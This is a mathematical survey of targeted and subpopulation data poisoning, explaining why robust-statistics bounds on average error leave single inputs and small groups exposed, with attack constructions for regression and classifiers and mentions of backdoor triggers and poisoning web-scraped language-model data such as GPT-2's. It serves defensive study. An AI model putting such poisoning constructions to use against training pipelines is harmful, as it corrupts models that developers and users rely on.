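# Targeted and subpopulation data poisoning: what bounds on average error do and do not protect

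## What do robust estimation bounds promise, and what do targeted attacks aim at?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms. Attackers have more opportunity now because developers gather training data from more sources than they can check. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Anyone with a handful of Reddit accounts could have added a page to that set.

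Since the 1960s, statisticians in the field of robust statistics have studied how to estimate a quantity when some unknown part of the data is wrong. More recently, computer scientists have extended the theory to data with very many dimensions and to the training of classifiers. The typical result is a bound on how far off the estimate, or the trained model's error rate, can be when bad data make up at most some small share of the total. Poisoned data are one kind of bad data, so these bounds protect against some poisoning attacks. Whether a bound helps against a particular attack depends on whether it limits the quantity the attacker cares about.

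### Contamination, the mean and the median

Let η, the contamination fraction, stand for the share of the training examples that the attacker controls. The classical model, which carries the name of the statistician Peter Huber, treats the data as draws from a mixture

(1 − η) P + η Q,

where P is the distribution of interest and Q can be any distribution at all. Huber's attacker only adds data, and picks Q without seeing the clean sample. Most recent work assumes someone more powerful. Under *strong contamination*, as Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes it, the attacker first looks at all n clean samples and then replaces any ηn of them with arbitrary points. A theorem that holds against this attacker also covers weaker ones, including someone who adds m poisoned examples to a clean set of n, for whom η = m/(n + m).

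Neither model limits the values of the bad points, so even one can ruin the mean. Suppose we take 1,000 measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and change one of them to 1,000,000. The mean jumps to about 1,000. The median hardly moves, because changing one measurement shifts it by at most one place in the sorted list.

With a whole share η of bad points, the attacker's best plan against the median is to put all of them far out on one side. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, works out the result for a standard normal distribution and a large sample. Write Φ(b) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below b. The displaced median b solves (1 − η) Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives

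b = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − η)) ).

The median shifts by about 0.013 standard deviations for η = 1% and about 0.14 for η = 10%. No choice of bad points moves it further.

### Influence, sensitivity and breakdown

Frank Hampel, another founder of the field, turned this comparison into general measures. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator T gives on data with distribution F, and mix in a tiny amount of data at a single point x. The *influence function* is the rate at which the estimate moves:

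IF(x) = lim(η → 0) [ T((1 − η)F + η δₓ) − T(F) ] / η,

where δₓ is the distribution that puts all its probability on x. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of the estimator.

For the mean, if the clean mean is μ, the mixture has mean (1 − η)μ + ηx, so IF(x) = x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median, let m(η) be the median of the mixture and let x lie above it. Then (1 − η) F(m(η)) = 1/2. Differentiating at η = 0 gives f(m) m′(0) = F(m) = 1/2, where f is the density of the clean data and m its median, so IF(x) = 1/(2f(m)). For x below the median, the same steps give −1/(2f(m)). The size of the influence doesn't depend on the distance from x to the median, so a bad point just above the median has the same influence as one a million units above it.

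The *gross-error sensitivity*, γ = sup |IF(x)| over all x, is the largest influence any single point can have. It is infinite for the mean. For the median of standard normal data it equals √(π/2), or about 1.25. Multiplying γ by η gives a first estimate of the worst damage. For the median at η = 1%, the estimate is 0.0125 and the exact value is 0.0127.

A derivative describes small contamination only. For large contamination the relevant measure is the *breakdown point*, the largest share of the sample that an attacker can replace without gaining the power to push the estimate arbitrarily far:

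(1/n) · max { m : sup |T(X′) − T(X)| < ∞ },

where X is the original sample and the supremum runs over all samples X′ that differ from it in at most m points. The mean has a breakdown point of 0. The median of n points has ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n, just under one half, and no estimator that moves along with the data when everything shifts by a constant can do better. Huber compared these measures to the engineering of a bridge, with the influence function for the effect of tiny loads and the breakdown point for the load at which the bridge collapses. In between, Loh reproduces a textbook rule of thumb: extrapolating from the influence function stays quite accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point. For the median that means η = 12.5%, where the extrapolation gives 0.157 and the true worst case is 0.180.

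All of this concerns the estimate T, a single number that summarises the whole dataset. One can also take the same derivative of a model's prediction at one input, but the classical theory starts with T.

### What the modern bounds limit

The oldest kind of modern bound limits the distance between the estimated and the true parameters. For the mean of data with p coordinates, this is the Euclidean distance ‖μ̂ − μ‖. If the clean data are normal with independent coordinates of variance 1, the best achievable error is of order √(p/n), the ordinary sampling error, plus a term of order η for the contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why no estimator can avoid the second term. Two normal distributions whose means are a distance of order η apart overlap so heavily that an attacker can add different bad data to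 each and make the two mixtures identical. The analyst then cannot tell which distribution the clean data came from, however many samples there are.

Reaching that error in practice took a long time. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of order η√p, which is about one standard deviation at 10,000 coordinates and 1% contamination. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either had an error that grew with the dimension like this or took time exponential in it. Two groups then found fast algorithms, and the better guarantee has a contamination error of order η√log(1/η), which does not depend on p.

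Weaker assumptions about the clean data make the bound worse. Suppose we know only that the variance in every direction is at most σ². The clean distribution could then have a share η of its points at a distance σ/√η from the rest, since these add only about η · σ²/η = σ² to the variance. They shift the mean by η · σ/√η = σ√η. An attacker can delete such points if they exist or fake them if they don't, so the best possible error is of order σ√η. At η = 1% and σ = 1 that is 0.1, ten times the figure for normal data. Neither bound involves a model's inputs or predictions. Both limit the error in the mean, which is an average over the population, and the Euclidean length combines the errors in all p coordinates into one number.

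A second kind of bound applies to models trained by minimising a loss. Let f̄(w) be the loss of a model with parameters w, averaged over the clean data distribution. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) study an algorithm that trains a model, removes examples with outlying gradients, and trains again. (An example's gradient gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and how fast it rises.) They assume that the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction. With probability at least 9/10, the algorithm then stops at parameters where the gradient of f̄ has length of order σ√η or less, apart from a small tolerance in the training itself. Small changes to these parameters can hardly improve the average loss. If the loss is also convex, so that any local minimum is a global one, there is also a bound on the *excess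 risk*, the gap f̄(w) − f̄(w₀) between the average loss of the trained model and that of the best one. This gap is of order rσ√η, where r is the radius of the set of allowed parameters. The average weights each kind of clean example by how common it is.

For classifiers the most direct quantity is the error rate on clean inputs,

Pr over x from D [ h(x) ≠ c(x) ],

where D is the distribution of inputs, h the learned rule and c the correct one. Learning theorists call the strong-contamination attacker, now free to change inputs and labels alike, *nasty noise*. The best error that any fixed rule can guarantee against it is about 2η, and a learner gets there simply by picking the rule with the fewest mistakes on the corrupted training set. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that rules which answer partly at random can bring this down to 3η/2, and to η when the learner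 knows the input distribution. The average is again over D, and for the randomised rules over their coin tosses as well.

The 2η comes from an example in which all the errors fall on one input. Suppose two candidate rules agree on every input except x₀, which makes up a share 2η of the distribution. The attacker flips the labels on half the copies of x₀, a share η of the data, so the training set looks the same whichever rule is correct. A fixed classifier has to give x₀ some label, and under one of the two rules that label is wrong. The classifier then exactly meets the optimal bound on average error but misclassifies x₀ every time.

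### What attackers want

Poisoning attacks differ in the errors the attacker wants to cause. An *availability attack* is meant to raise the average error until the model is useless. In an early example that NIST describes, researchers added spam full of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. A *targeted attack* is meant to change the prediction for one or a few inputs chosen in advance. In a *trigger attack*, or backdoor, the attacker wants the model to err on any input that carries a chosen pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. A *subpopulation attack* is meant to raise the error on a natural subgroup, such as the faces of people in one age band, including people the attacker has never seen. Unlike a trigger attack, it doesn't require the attacker to tamper with inputs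 once the model is in use.

Jagielski and colleagues measure success with two quantities. Let S be the clean training set, B the poisoned examples, and A(S) the model that the learning algorithm A produces from S. A *filter function* g marks the inputs under attack with g(x) = 1 and all others with g(x) = 0. Then

target damage = E[ 1{A(S ∪ B)(x) ≠ y} − 1{A(S)(x) ≠ y} | g(x) = 1 ],

collateral damage = E[ 1{A(S ∪ B)(x) ≠ y} − 1{A(S)(x) ≠ y} | g(x) = 0 ].

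The expectation is over inputs x and correct labels y from the clean distribution, and 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A target damage of 0.5 means the error rate on the attacked inputs rose by 50 percentage points. A subpopulation attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage from few poisoned examples.

Most attack goals can be ordered by how many inputs the filter marks. If it marks every input, the attack is an availability attack, and there can be no collateral damage because no inputs fall outside the target. If it marks one input or a short list, the attack is targeted, and subpopulation attacks lie in between. Trigger attacks fit this ordering less well because inputs with the trigger pattern hardly ever occur in the clean distribution, so a filter for them would mark almost nothing. For these attacks, Jagielski and colleagues measure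 target damage on clean inputs with the pattern added, and collateral damage on the whole unaltered distribution.

The bounds apply directly to an availability attack, which aims to raise the average error rate. If the poisoned model errs on at most 2η of the clean distribution, the attack cannot raise that rate by more than 2η. The other attacks aim at part of that distribution or at inputs from outside it. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) gives a small example of the harm an average can hide. Half of a population has the label 0 and half the label 1, and the learner must answer 0 for everyone or 1 for everyone. The training labels are almost evenly split, so altering a few can switch the answer. When it switches, the average error stays near one half and the excess risk near zero, but the model goes from being right about everyone in one half of the population to being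 wrong about all of them. Which of the three kinds of bound, if any, restricts an attacker who targets one input, one group, or every input with a trigger on it?

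## Why can a small average error hide a large error on one input or group?

Average error weights the error on each input by how common that input is, so a large error on a rare input or group barely changes the average. The amount that a given error on a group adds to the average can be calculated exactly and depends only on the group's size. For a single input, the effect also depends on the type of model, which determines how much an error on that input must spread to others.

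### Groups

Let p now stand for the share of clean inputs that belong to the attacked group. Weighting the target and collateral damage of Jagielski and colleagues by the shares of the two groups gives the change for the whole population:

change in average error = p × target damage + (1 − p) × collateral damage.

Suppose a theorem guarantees that the average error rises by at most B. If the attack doesn't make the model more accurate outside the group, it follows that

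target damage ≤ B/p.

With η = 1%, the 2η bound on the error rate gives B = 2%. A group that makes up 20% of the population can lose up to 10 percentage points of accuracy, and a group of 4% can lose up to 50. The bound does not protect a group of 2% or less, because it allows the group's error rate to rise by 100 points, the maximum possible. The limit B/p is attainable. In the earlier example, a fixed classifier always misclassifies one input x₀ with a share 2η of the distribution, so p and B both equal 2η and the target damage is 1.

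If the poisoned model improves outside the group, the collateral damage is negative and can cancel some or all of the harm. Raising the error by 50 points in a group that makes up 10% of the population adds 5 points to the average, and an improvement of about 5.6 points for everyone else would cancel that. In Hu, Peale and Shen's example, the damage is 1 in one half of the population and −1 in the other, so the average damage is 0. Bounding the error itself instead of its rise keeps this cancellation from hiding a large error. Errors cannot be negative, so if the poisoned model's average error is at most B, its error within a group that makes up a fraction p of the population is at most B/p, whatever happens elsewhere.

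An attacker also needs few bad examples to target a small group. Suppose a learner treats each group separately and gives it the majority label among its training examples. To change the label of a group that makes up a fraction p of the clean data, the attacker needs roughly one bad example for every clean one in the group, or about p/(1 + p) of the training set. For a group of 0.1%, this is about 0.1% of the training data. The model is then wrong about everyone in the group, but its average error rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, well within the 2η bound.

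The same argument covers squared errors. If the mean squared error over the population is R, then the mean squared error within the group is at most R/p, so the typical error there can be up to 1/√p times the typical error overall. The argument gives no bound at a single input when inputs vary continuously, because each input has a weight of zero. A bound there can only come from how the model's prediction at that input is tied to its predictions at others.

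### One input in linear regression

Linear regression makes every prediction with the same parameter vector, so one might expect that an attacker could not change the prediction at one input by much without changing the others too.

Write d for the number of input coordinates. The label is y = xᵀβ + noise, the coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. If the learner's estimate differs from β by a vector δ, its prediction at x is off by xᵀδ. The root-mean-square error over the population is

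√E[(xᵀδ)²] = √(δᵀ E[xxᵀ] δ) = ‖δ‖,

because E[xxᵀ] is the identity matrix. With inputs like these, a bound on the parameter error is therefore also a bound on the average prediction error, an equality that Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, also use.

At a particular input x, the error can be as large as ‖x‖‖δ‖, which happens when δ points along x. The squared length of x is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so a typical input has a length close to √d. The error at such an input can therefore be about √d times the root-mean-square error, or about 100 times with 10,000 coordinates.

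The attacker still has to produce a δ that points in the right direction. Here the argument from indistinguishable distributions, which earlier showed that no estimator of a mean can avoid an error of order η, gives more than it did there. The *total variation distance* t between two distributions P₁ and P₂ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Suppose P₁ is the true distribution. The attacker adds bad data only where P₂ has the higher density, in proportion to the excess. If P₂ is the true one, the attacker does the reverse. In both cases the mixture is proportional to the larger of the two densities at every point. The area under that upper curve is 1 + t, so the bad data make up a share t/(1 + t) of the mixture. An attacker with a share η can therefore merge any two distributions with

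t ≤ η/(1 − η).

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) describes this recipe. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses it to prove a general lower bound. For any measure of error, no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than the largest distance, by that measure, between two parameter values whose distributions are within η/(1 − η) of each other. The bound therefore depends on how error is measured, and the attacker measures it at x.

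For two linear models whose parameters differ by a vector Δ, the distance t is easy to bound. At a fixed input x′ the two models give normal labels with means |x′ᵀΔ| apart. The total variation distance between those is at most |x′ᵀΔ|/(σ√(2π)). Over the population, x′ᵀΔ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖Δ‖, so its average absolute value is ‖Δ‖√(2/π). Multiplying the two gives

t ≤ ‖Δ‖/(πσ).

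The attacker can make any two parameter vectors up to πησ apart indistinguishable. With σ = 1 and η = 1%, this distance is about 0.031. The bound depends only on the length of Δ, so the attacker can point Δ in any direction, including that of x.

With d = 10,000 and ‖x‖ = 100, the two models then differ by 0.031 × 100 ≈ 3.1 at x, and by about 0.031 at a typical other input. The poisoned data have the same distribution whichever model is true, so any learner gives the same answer in both cases and must be off by at least 1.57 at x in one of them. Least squares with unlimited data predicts the midpoint and is off by 1.57 in both. If β has length 1, the correct predictions have a standard deviation of 1 across the population, so an error of 1.57 is larger than a typical prediction. The mean squared error of least squares on fresh inputs rises by about 0.00025, from the 1 due to noise alone.

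Each bad example in this construction could easily have turned up in a clean sample. For a shift this small, the density of the bad examples is close to π · max(ez, 0) times the density of the clean data, where e is the example's noise divided by σ and z is its input's coordinate along the direction of x. Their noise therefore has the same sign as z. The argument applies to every estimator, including the bounded-influence regression methods that statisticians designed to limit the effect of each training example.

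*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best achievable parameter error in this setting as a constant times σ(√(d/n) + η), where n is the number of training examples. With plenty of data, the error at x is therefore at most of order ση√d, which the attack above achieves. The paper's main result is for a weaker attacker who can corrupt labels but not inputs. The contamination term, ση, then shrinks by a factor of √log(nη²/d + e), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. In the example, ten billion training examples would make that factor about 2. The estimator that achieves this smaller error has to search over all directions, and the paper gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do as well.

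An attacker who replaces examples instead of adding them can choose a direction just as freely. Li and Neykov pair samples from two models so that, with probability at least 3/4, the samples differ in at most ηn examples, the number the attacker may replace. The attacker can then make the two datasets identical. Their bound holds for every *star-shaped* class of functions, meaning a class that contains every version of its functions shrunk towards a fixed centre. The linear functions whose parameters lie along the direction of x form such a class, so the bound applies to that direction on its own.

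Their results also show that the error depends heavily on the noise. For normal noise, contamination adds a term of order η² to the best achievable average squared error, up to a logarithmic factor. If we know only that the noise has bounded variance, and it may depend on the input, the term is of order η. At η = 1%, this raises the root-mean-square error from order 0.01 to order 0.1. If the estimation error points along x, and x has 10,000 coordinates, the error on x is then of order 10.

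### Why sampling error behaves differently

Even with clean data, the learner makes an error δ because the sample is finite. In least squares with n examples, δ is approximately normal with variance σ²/n in every direction, so its length is about σ√(d/n). At a fixed input x, the error xᵀδ has a standard deviation of σ‖x‖/√n, which is also about σ√(d/n) because ‖x‖ is about √d. The error at x is therefore about the same size as the average error, without the factor of √d.

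The attack's error differs from sampling error in its direction. A random vector in 10,000 dimensions typically has only about a hundredth of its length along any direction fixed in advance. With about 40 million clean examples, the sampling error would be as long as the error in the attack, 0.0157, but the error at x would typically be only about 0.016. An error of 1.57 at x would be a hundred standard deviations out. The average error is therefore a fair guide to the error at an ordinary input when the data is clean, but not when an attacker chooses δ based on x.

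If the learner knows that at most ten of the 10,000 coefficients are nonzero, the attacker has fewer options. Two parameter vectors with this property differ in at most 20 coordinates, so the attacker can do no better than use the 20 largest coordinates of x. For an ordinary input, these have a combined length of about 15, so the error at x can be about 15 times the average error instead of 100 times. Yet in Li and Neykov's results for sparse regression, the contamination term in the average error has the same order as before. Two problems with the same average guarantee can therefore differ a lot in how much error an attacker can cause at a single input.

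Classifiers also have such a gap. It grows with the *VC dimension* of the class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

### Regression from nearby examples

A linear model has a fixed form, and the attacker above used bad examples from all over the input space. Nonparametric regression assumes only that the unknown function is smooth, and it estimates the value at x from training examples near x. Zhao and Wan (2023) point out in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* that an attacker can therefore make the share of bad data large near x while keeping it small in the whole set.

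In this setting, the attacker knows everything, including the true function f and the learner's method, and can change the labels of up to q of the N training examples. The contamination fraction is η = q/N. The function f is *Lipschitz*, meaning its values at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. The inputs are spread over a bounded d-dimensional region, with no part too sparse or too dense.

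Ordinary kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the labels within a distance h of x, called the bandwidth. One label changed to a huge number ruins it. Zhao and Wan replace the average with

f̂₀(x) = the s with |s| ≤ M that minimises Σᵢ K((x − Xᵢ)/h) φ(Yᵢ − s).

Here K gives the weights and M is a known bound on |f|. The Huber loss φ(u) equals u² when |u| ≤ T and 2T|u| − T² otherwise. Because φ grows only linearly for large errors, each label has limited influence on the estimate.

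The best attack on this estimator concentrates on a small region. About Nhᵈ examples lie within a distance h of x. If the attacker changes q < Nhᵈ of them, the prediction at x moves by about Tq/(Nhᵈ) = Tη/hᵈ. This shift affects a region of volume about hᵈ, so it adds about T²η²/hᵈ to the mean squared error. If q is larger than Nhᵈ, the attacker can control the predictions in a region of volume about η and make them wrong by about T, which adds about T²η. Spreading the same q changes evenly would shift every prediction by about Tη and add only about T²η². At η = 1%, concentrating the changes can add up to 100 times as much mean squared error as spreading them evenly.

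The resulting upper bounds, up to constants, are

mean squared error: T²η · min{η/hᵈ, 1} + h² + 1/(Nhᵈ),

worst-point error: Tη/hᵈ + h + ln N/√(Nhᵈ).

The worst-point error is the largest error at any input. In both lines, the first term comes from the attack and the others are the usual errors of kernel regression on clean data. The second line depends on no region being too sparse. If the density of inputs can come arbitrarily close to zero, a few bad labels outnumber the clean ones in the sparsest region, and no useful bound on the worst-point error remains.

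### The best any method can do

Zhao and Wan also prove limits that apply to every estimator, with the same device of merging two possibilities. One candidate function is zero everywhere. The other is a tent with height Lr at its centre, which falls to zero at a distance r. At an input where the tent has height u, the two label distributions are normal with means u apart, and the attacker can make them identical by changing at most a share u/(2σ) of the labels there. The tent has a height of order r over a volume of order rᵈ, so the attacker needs to change a share of order rᵈ⁺¹ of all labels. A budget of η therefore pays for a tent of radius

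r ≈ η^(1/(d+1)).

The learner cannot tell whether the tent is real. If it guesses wrong, its error at the centre is of order r, and its mean squared error is about r² · rᵈ. With the clean-data terms added, the lower bounds are

worst-point error: η^(1/(d+1)) + N^(−1/(d+2)),

mean squared error: η^((d+2)/(d+1)) + N^(−2/(d+2)).

The contamination terms at η = 1%, ignoring constants, come out as follows.

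| Input dimension d | Mean squared error | Its square root | Worst-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

As the dimension grows, the average error stays small while the worst-point error approaches the size of the function itself. With a million examples in three dimensions, the clean-data term in the mean squared error is about 0.004, as large as the attack's contribution. At the worst point, the clean-data term is about 0.06, a fifth of the error the attacker can cause.

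An attacker who cannot choose where the bad labels fall raises the average error much less than one who can. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) treats inputs on a fixed grid and finds a contamination term of order η² in the squared average error. At η = 1%, η² is 0.0001, compared with 0.003 for the concentrated attack in three dimensions.

### Repairing spikes with smoothness

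With a bandwidth h of order η^(1/(d+1)), or N^(−1/(d+2)) if that is larger, the Huber estimator matches the lower bound on worst-point error up to logarithmic factors. But so wide a bandwidth blurs the estimate everywhere, which raises the average error. In three dimensions at η = 1%, the h² term alone is about 0.1, while the lower bound on average error is 0.003. A narrow bandwidth avoids the blur, but the attacker can then control most of the labels in some neighbourhoods, causing tall, thin spikes in the estimate there.

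Zhao and Wan remove the spikes in a separate step. They replace f̂₀ with the Lipschitz function closest to it:

f̂c = the g that minimises ∫ |f̂₀(x) − g(x)| dx, among functions whose partial derivatives are at most L in size.

A function that can only change slowly cannot follow a thin spike, so the surrounding estimates, which are still reliable, determine its values at the spike. Absolute distance matters here because squared distance would penalize cutting off a tall spike so heavily that the solution would stay closer to f̂₀ and might keep part of the spike.

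The corrected estimator's mean squared error is at most of order (η ln N)^((d+2)/(d+1)) plus the clean-data terms. This matches the lower bound up to logarithms. The rate follows from how tall a spike the attack can create. The attack can add a total error, integrated over all inputs, of order η up to logarithms. A Lipschitz bump of height H needs a base of radius about H/L, so its volume is of order Hᵈ⁺¹. Setting this volume equal to η gives H ≈ η^(1/(d+1)). The mean squared error is then of order Hᵈ⁺², or η^((d+2)/(d+1)), the same as for the tent.

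One example uses 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, with labels equal to f(x) = sin(2πx) plus normal noise of standard deviation 1, and h = 0.05. Each neighbourhood holds about 1,000 examples. With 500 altered labels, half around 0.25 and half around 0.75, the attacker controls about a quarter of the labels in the worst neighbourhoods, and the Huber estimate stays close to f. With 2,000 altered labels, the attacker has a majority around both points and the Huber estimate has a large spike at each, but the corrected estimate stays close to f.

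They also compared several methods in one and two dimensions while raising the number of altered labels from 0 to 5,000 out of 10,000, with 1,000 trials for each setting. The Huber estimator was much better than kernel regression when the attacker picked examples at random, but only slightly better when the attacker altered the labels closest to two randomly chosen points. The trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest labels, worked against small random attacks but failed against concentrated ones, because it removes the same share of labels everywhere and the attacker had put the bad ones in two places. The corrected estimator did well against every attack they tried.

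The correction leaves the worst-point bound unchanged, and the tent shows why no other method could do better. A tent has slope L, the steepest the true function may be, so projecting onto Lipschitz functions doesn't change it. An attacker who builds a tent instead of a spike causes a smaller error, but one that no smoothness check can distinguish from the truth. At η = 1% in three dimensions, the tent's height is still about 0.32. The method also needs a value for L, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the dimension, so Zhao and Wan intend it mainly for low-dimensional problems.

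### Smoother functions

Assuming more smoothness makes the tent harder to hide, but the average and worst-point errors still differ. *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) studies functions of one variable whose second derivative is square-integrable. Its lower bound uses two functions that differ only on an interval of length η, where the attacker overwrites every label. One function is zero, and the other reaches a height of about η on that interval. This gives a worst-point error of at least order η and a root-mean-square error of at least order η^(3/2). At η = 1%, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

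They also prove upper bounds for smoothing splines, a standard method that penalises curvature. Once the attack outweighs the noise, the root-mean-square error is at most of order η^(2/3) and the worst-point error at most of order η^(3/5), about 0.05 and 0.06 at η = 1%. These upper bounds are far above the lower bounds, so the true rates for this class could lie anywhere in between.

Chen and colleagues give matching bounds for a different model, in which each observation is a whole noisy curve and a share η of the curves is bad. The attacker cannot concentrate bad data in one region, since every curve covers all inputs, but can still hide a large error at one point. Two functions become indistinguishable when their root-mean-square distance is of order η, and a tall bump can have a root-mean-square size that small if it is narrow. For Lipschitz-like functions, the best achievable error at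 the worst point is of order η^(2/3), about 0.05 at η = 1%, while the root-mean-square error that contamination forces on the learner is of order 0.01.

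## How much harder is it to protect one known input than the average?

For classifiers, learning theory gives a fairly complete answer, which depends on the VC dimension d of the class from which the learner picks its classifier. The average error that an attacker can force by poisoning doesn't depend on d, but the share of inputs at risk from an attacker who targets one known input grows with d.

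### Untargeted corruption

The oldest result concerns *malicious noise*, in which each training example has a probability η of coming from an attacker instead of the clean distribution. In 1993 the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no fixed rule can then guarantee an error below

η/(1 − η),

which is about 1.01% for η = 1%. The argument again uses two classifiers that disagree on a single input x₀, which now makes up a share η/(1 − η) of the clean distribution. If the attacker always submits x₀ with the wrong label, the training set holds as many wrong copies as correct ones.

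The figure for nasty noise, 2η, is about twice as large because that attacker chooses which examples to replace. Replacing a correctly labeled copy of x₀ with a mislabeled one removes evidence for the correct label and adds evidence for the wrong one.

Picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the corrupted data achieves error 2η because the attacker can replace at most ηn of the n examples. Suppose some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on clean data. It makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted set, so the learner's pick does too. The pick can make at most ηn more on the original examples that the attacker removed, so its error on the original sample is at most 2η. Its error on the whole population is at most 2η plus a sampling term, which is the only part that depends on the VC dimension and which shrinks to zero as n grows. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the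 same argument bounds the excess error, the gap to the best classifier, by 2η plus a sampling term.

### What changes when the attacker knows the input

A loan applicant who can alter a bank's training data cares about one decision. To model this, let the attacker see the test input x and its correct label y before choosing the poison. Write A(S′) for the classifier that the learner A produces from a training set S′, and let S′ range over all sets that differ from the clean sample S in at most ηn examples. The two kinds of error are

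untargeted: E over S of [ max over S′ of Pr over (x, y) [ A(S′)(x) ≠ y ] ],

targeted: E over S of [ Pr over (x, y) [ A(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′ ] ].

For untargeted error, the attacker must choose one poisoned set for all inputs, so a single budget has to cause every error. For targeted error, the attacker knows the input first and can choose a different poisoned set for each one, using the full budget each time. Targeted error is the share of inputs that this attacker can make the model get wrong. It is never smaller than untargeted error, because the attacker could use the same poisoned set for every input.

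Suppose a class with d = 51 can label 51 inputs in every possible way, so the learner can't infer the label of one from the labels of the others. One input makes up 97.5% of the distribution, and each of the other 50 makes up 0.05%. The training set has 100,000 examples, so each rare input appears about 50 times. With η = 0.1%, the attacker can replace 100 examples.

An attacker who must commit to one poisoned set can replace every copy of two rare inputs, so the learner has to guess their labels. If the learner uses the majority label for each input, the attacker need only relabel just over half the copies, about 26 per input, and the budget covers three inputs and nearly a fourth. Four inputs make up 0.2% of the distribution, which is 2η.

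An attacker who knows which input the learner will be tested on needs to attack only that input. The 100 replacements are about twice as many as it takes to erase any one of the 50 rare inputs, so all of them are vulnerable, and the targeted error of the majority rule is 2.5%.

Other rules can't do much better. The attacker can give every copy of the tested input the label 0, or give every copy the label 1, and both poisoned sets are within budget whichever label is correct. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the learner answers 1 on these two sets. If the correct label is 0, the attacker can force an error with probability max(p₀, p₁). If it is 1, the attacker can force one with probability 1 − min(p₀, p₁). When both labels are equally likely, the average of these is

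1/2 + |p₀ − p₁|/2,

which is at least one half. Every learner, even one that answers at random, therefore has a targeted error of at least 1.25% for some assignment of labels.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction to prove a general lower bound, with d − 1 rare inputs of weight η/2 each and labels drawn at random. The proof covers every sample size n from 1/η upwards, including small samples in which a rare input may have more copies than the attacker can alter. Each rare input has ηn/2 copies on average, so by Markov's inequality the number of copies exceeds the attacker's budget at most half the time. This step weakens the bound by a factor of two, and a simpler treatment of random answers weakens it by another factor of two. The resulting bound on the targeted error is η(d − 1)/16, or 0.31% in the example.

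### Budgets that shrink relative to the data

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) found in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that a learner can still bring the targeted error as close to zero as it likes by collecting more data. This holds for any class that is learnable without an attack, as long as the number b of replaced examples grows more slowly than n, as √n does.

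One of their methods draws √(n/b) training examples at random and trains on those alone. With a million examples, 100 of them bad, it trains on 100 examples. The chance that any of these is bad is at most √(b/n), or 1%. The method fails if the attacker knows in advance which examples the learner will draw.

Another method, which doesn't depend on secrecy, splits the data into √(bn) groups, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. In the same example there are 10,000 groups of 100, and 100 bad examples can spoil at most 1% of the groups. If the attacker can also reorder the data, a hash function assigns examples to groups so that their order doesn't matter. In both methods the number of examples behind each classifier grows as b/n shrinks, so the error goes to zero. The drawback is that each classifier learns from only 100 of the million examples.

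### A fixed share of bad data

Hanneke and colleagues kept the vote and analysed it for a fixed η. They split the data into about 7ηn groups of 1/(7η) examples. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, this gives 700 groups of about 143 examples each. The attacker's 100 replacements can affect at most one group in seven, and the proof allows for one in six to cover rounding.

Suppose fewer than a sixth of the classifiers trained on clean groups get x wrong. After the attack, fewer than a third can be wrong, so the vote is still right. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more get x wrong is at most six times the average error of a classifier trained on 143 clean examples. If the class contains a perfect classifier, a known algorithm trained on m clean examples has an average error of at most d/(m + 1), which here is at most 7ηd. Multiplying by six gives

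targeted error ≤ 42ηd.

Together with the lower bound, this shows that the best achievable targeted error is of order ηd. The constants, 1/16 and 42, are far apart, and the upper bound is below 1 only when ηd is less than about 2.4%. In the 51-input example, 42ηd is about 2.1, so the upper bound is uninformative, although the majority rule keeps the error to 2.5%.

The vote need not belong to the original class. For instance, a majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not linear. Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that outputs a single linear classifier, with a targeted error of at most 20ηd³.

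A construction by Gao and colleagues shows that a learner must give up some clean accuracy to protect against a fixed η. Inputs lie on two circles in three-dimensional space, one above the other. Points on the upper circle have the label 1 and points on the lower circle have the label 0, so a horizontal plane through the origin separates them. To attack x, the attacker swaps the labels on an arc around x that holds a share η/3 of the data, and on the arc directly opposite it through the origin. This takes about 2ηn/3 changes, which is within the budget. A tilted plane through the origin now fits every label, so the poisoned set looks like a clean sample from another problem of the same kind. A learner that is very accurate on clean data will learn the swapped labels and get x wrong.

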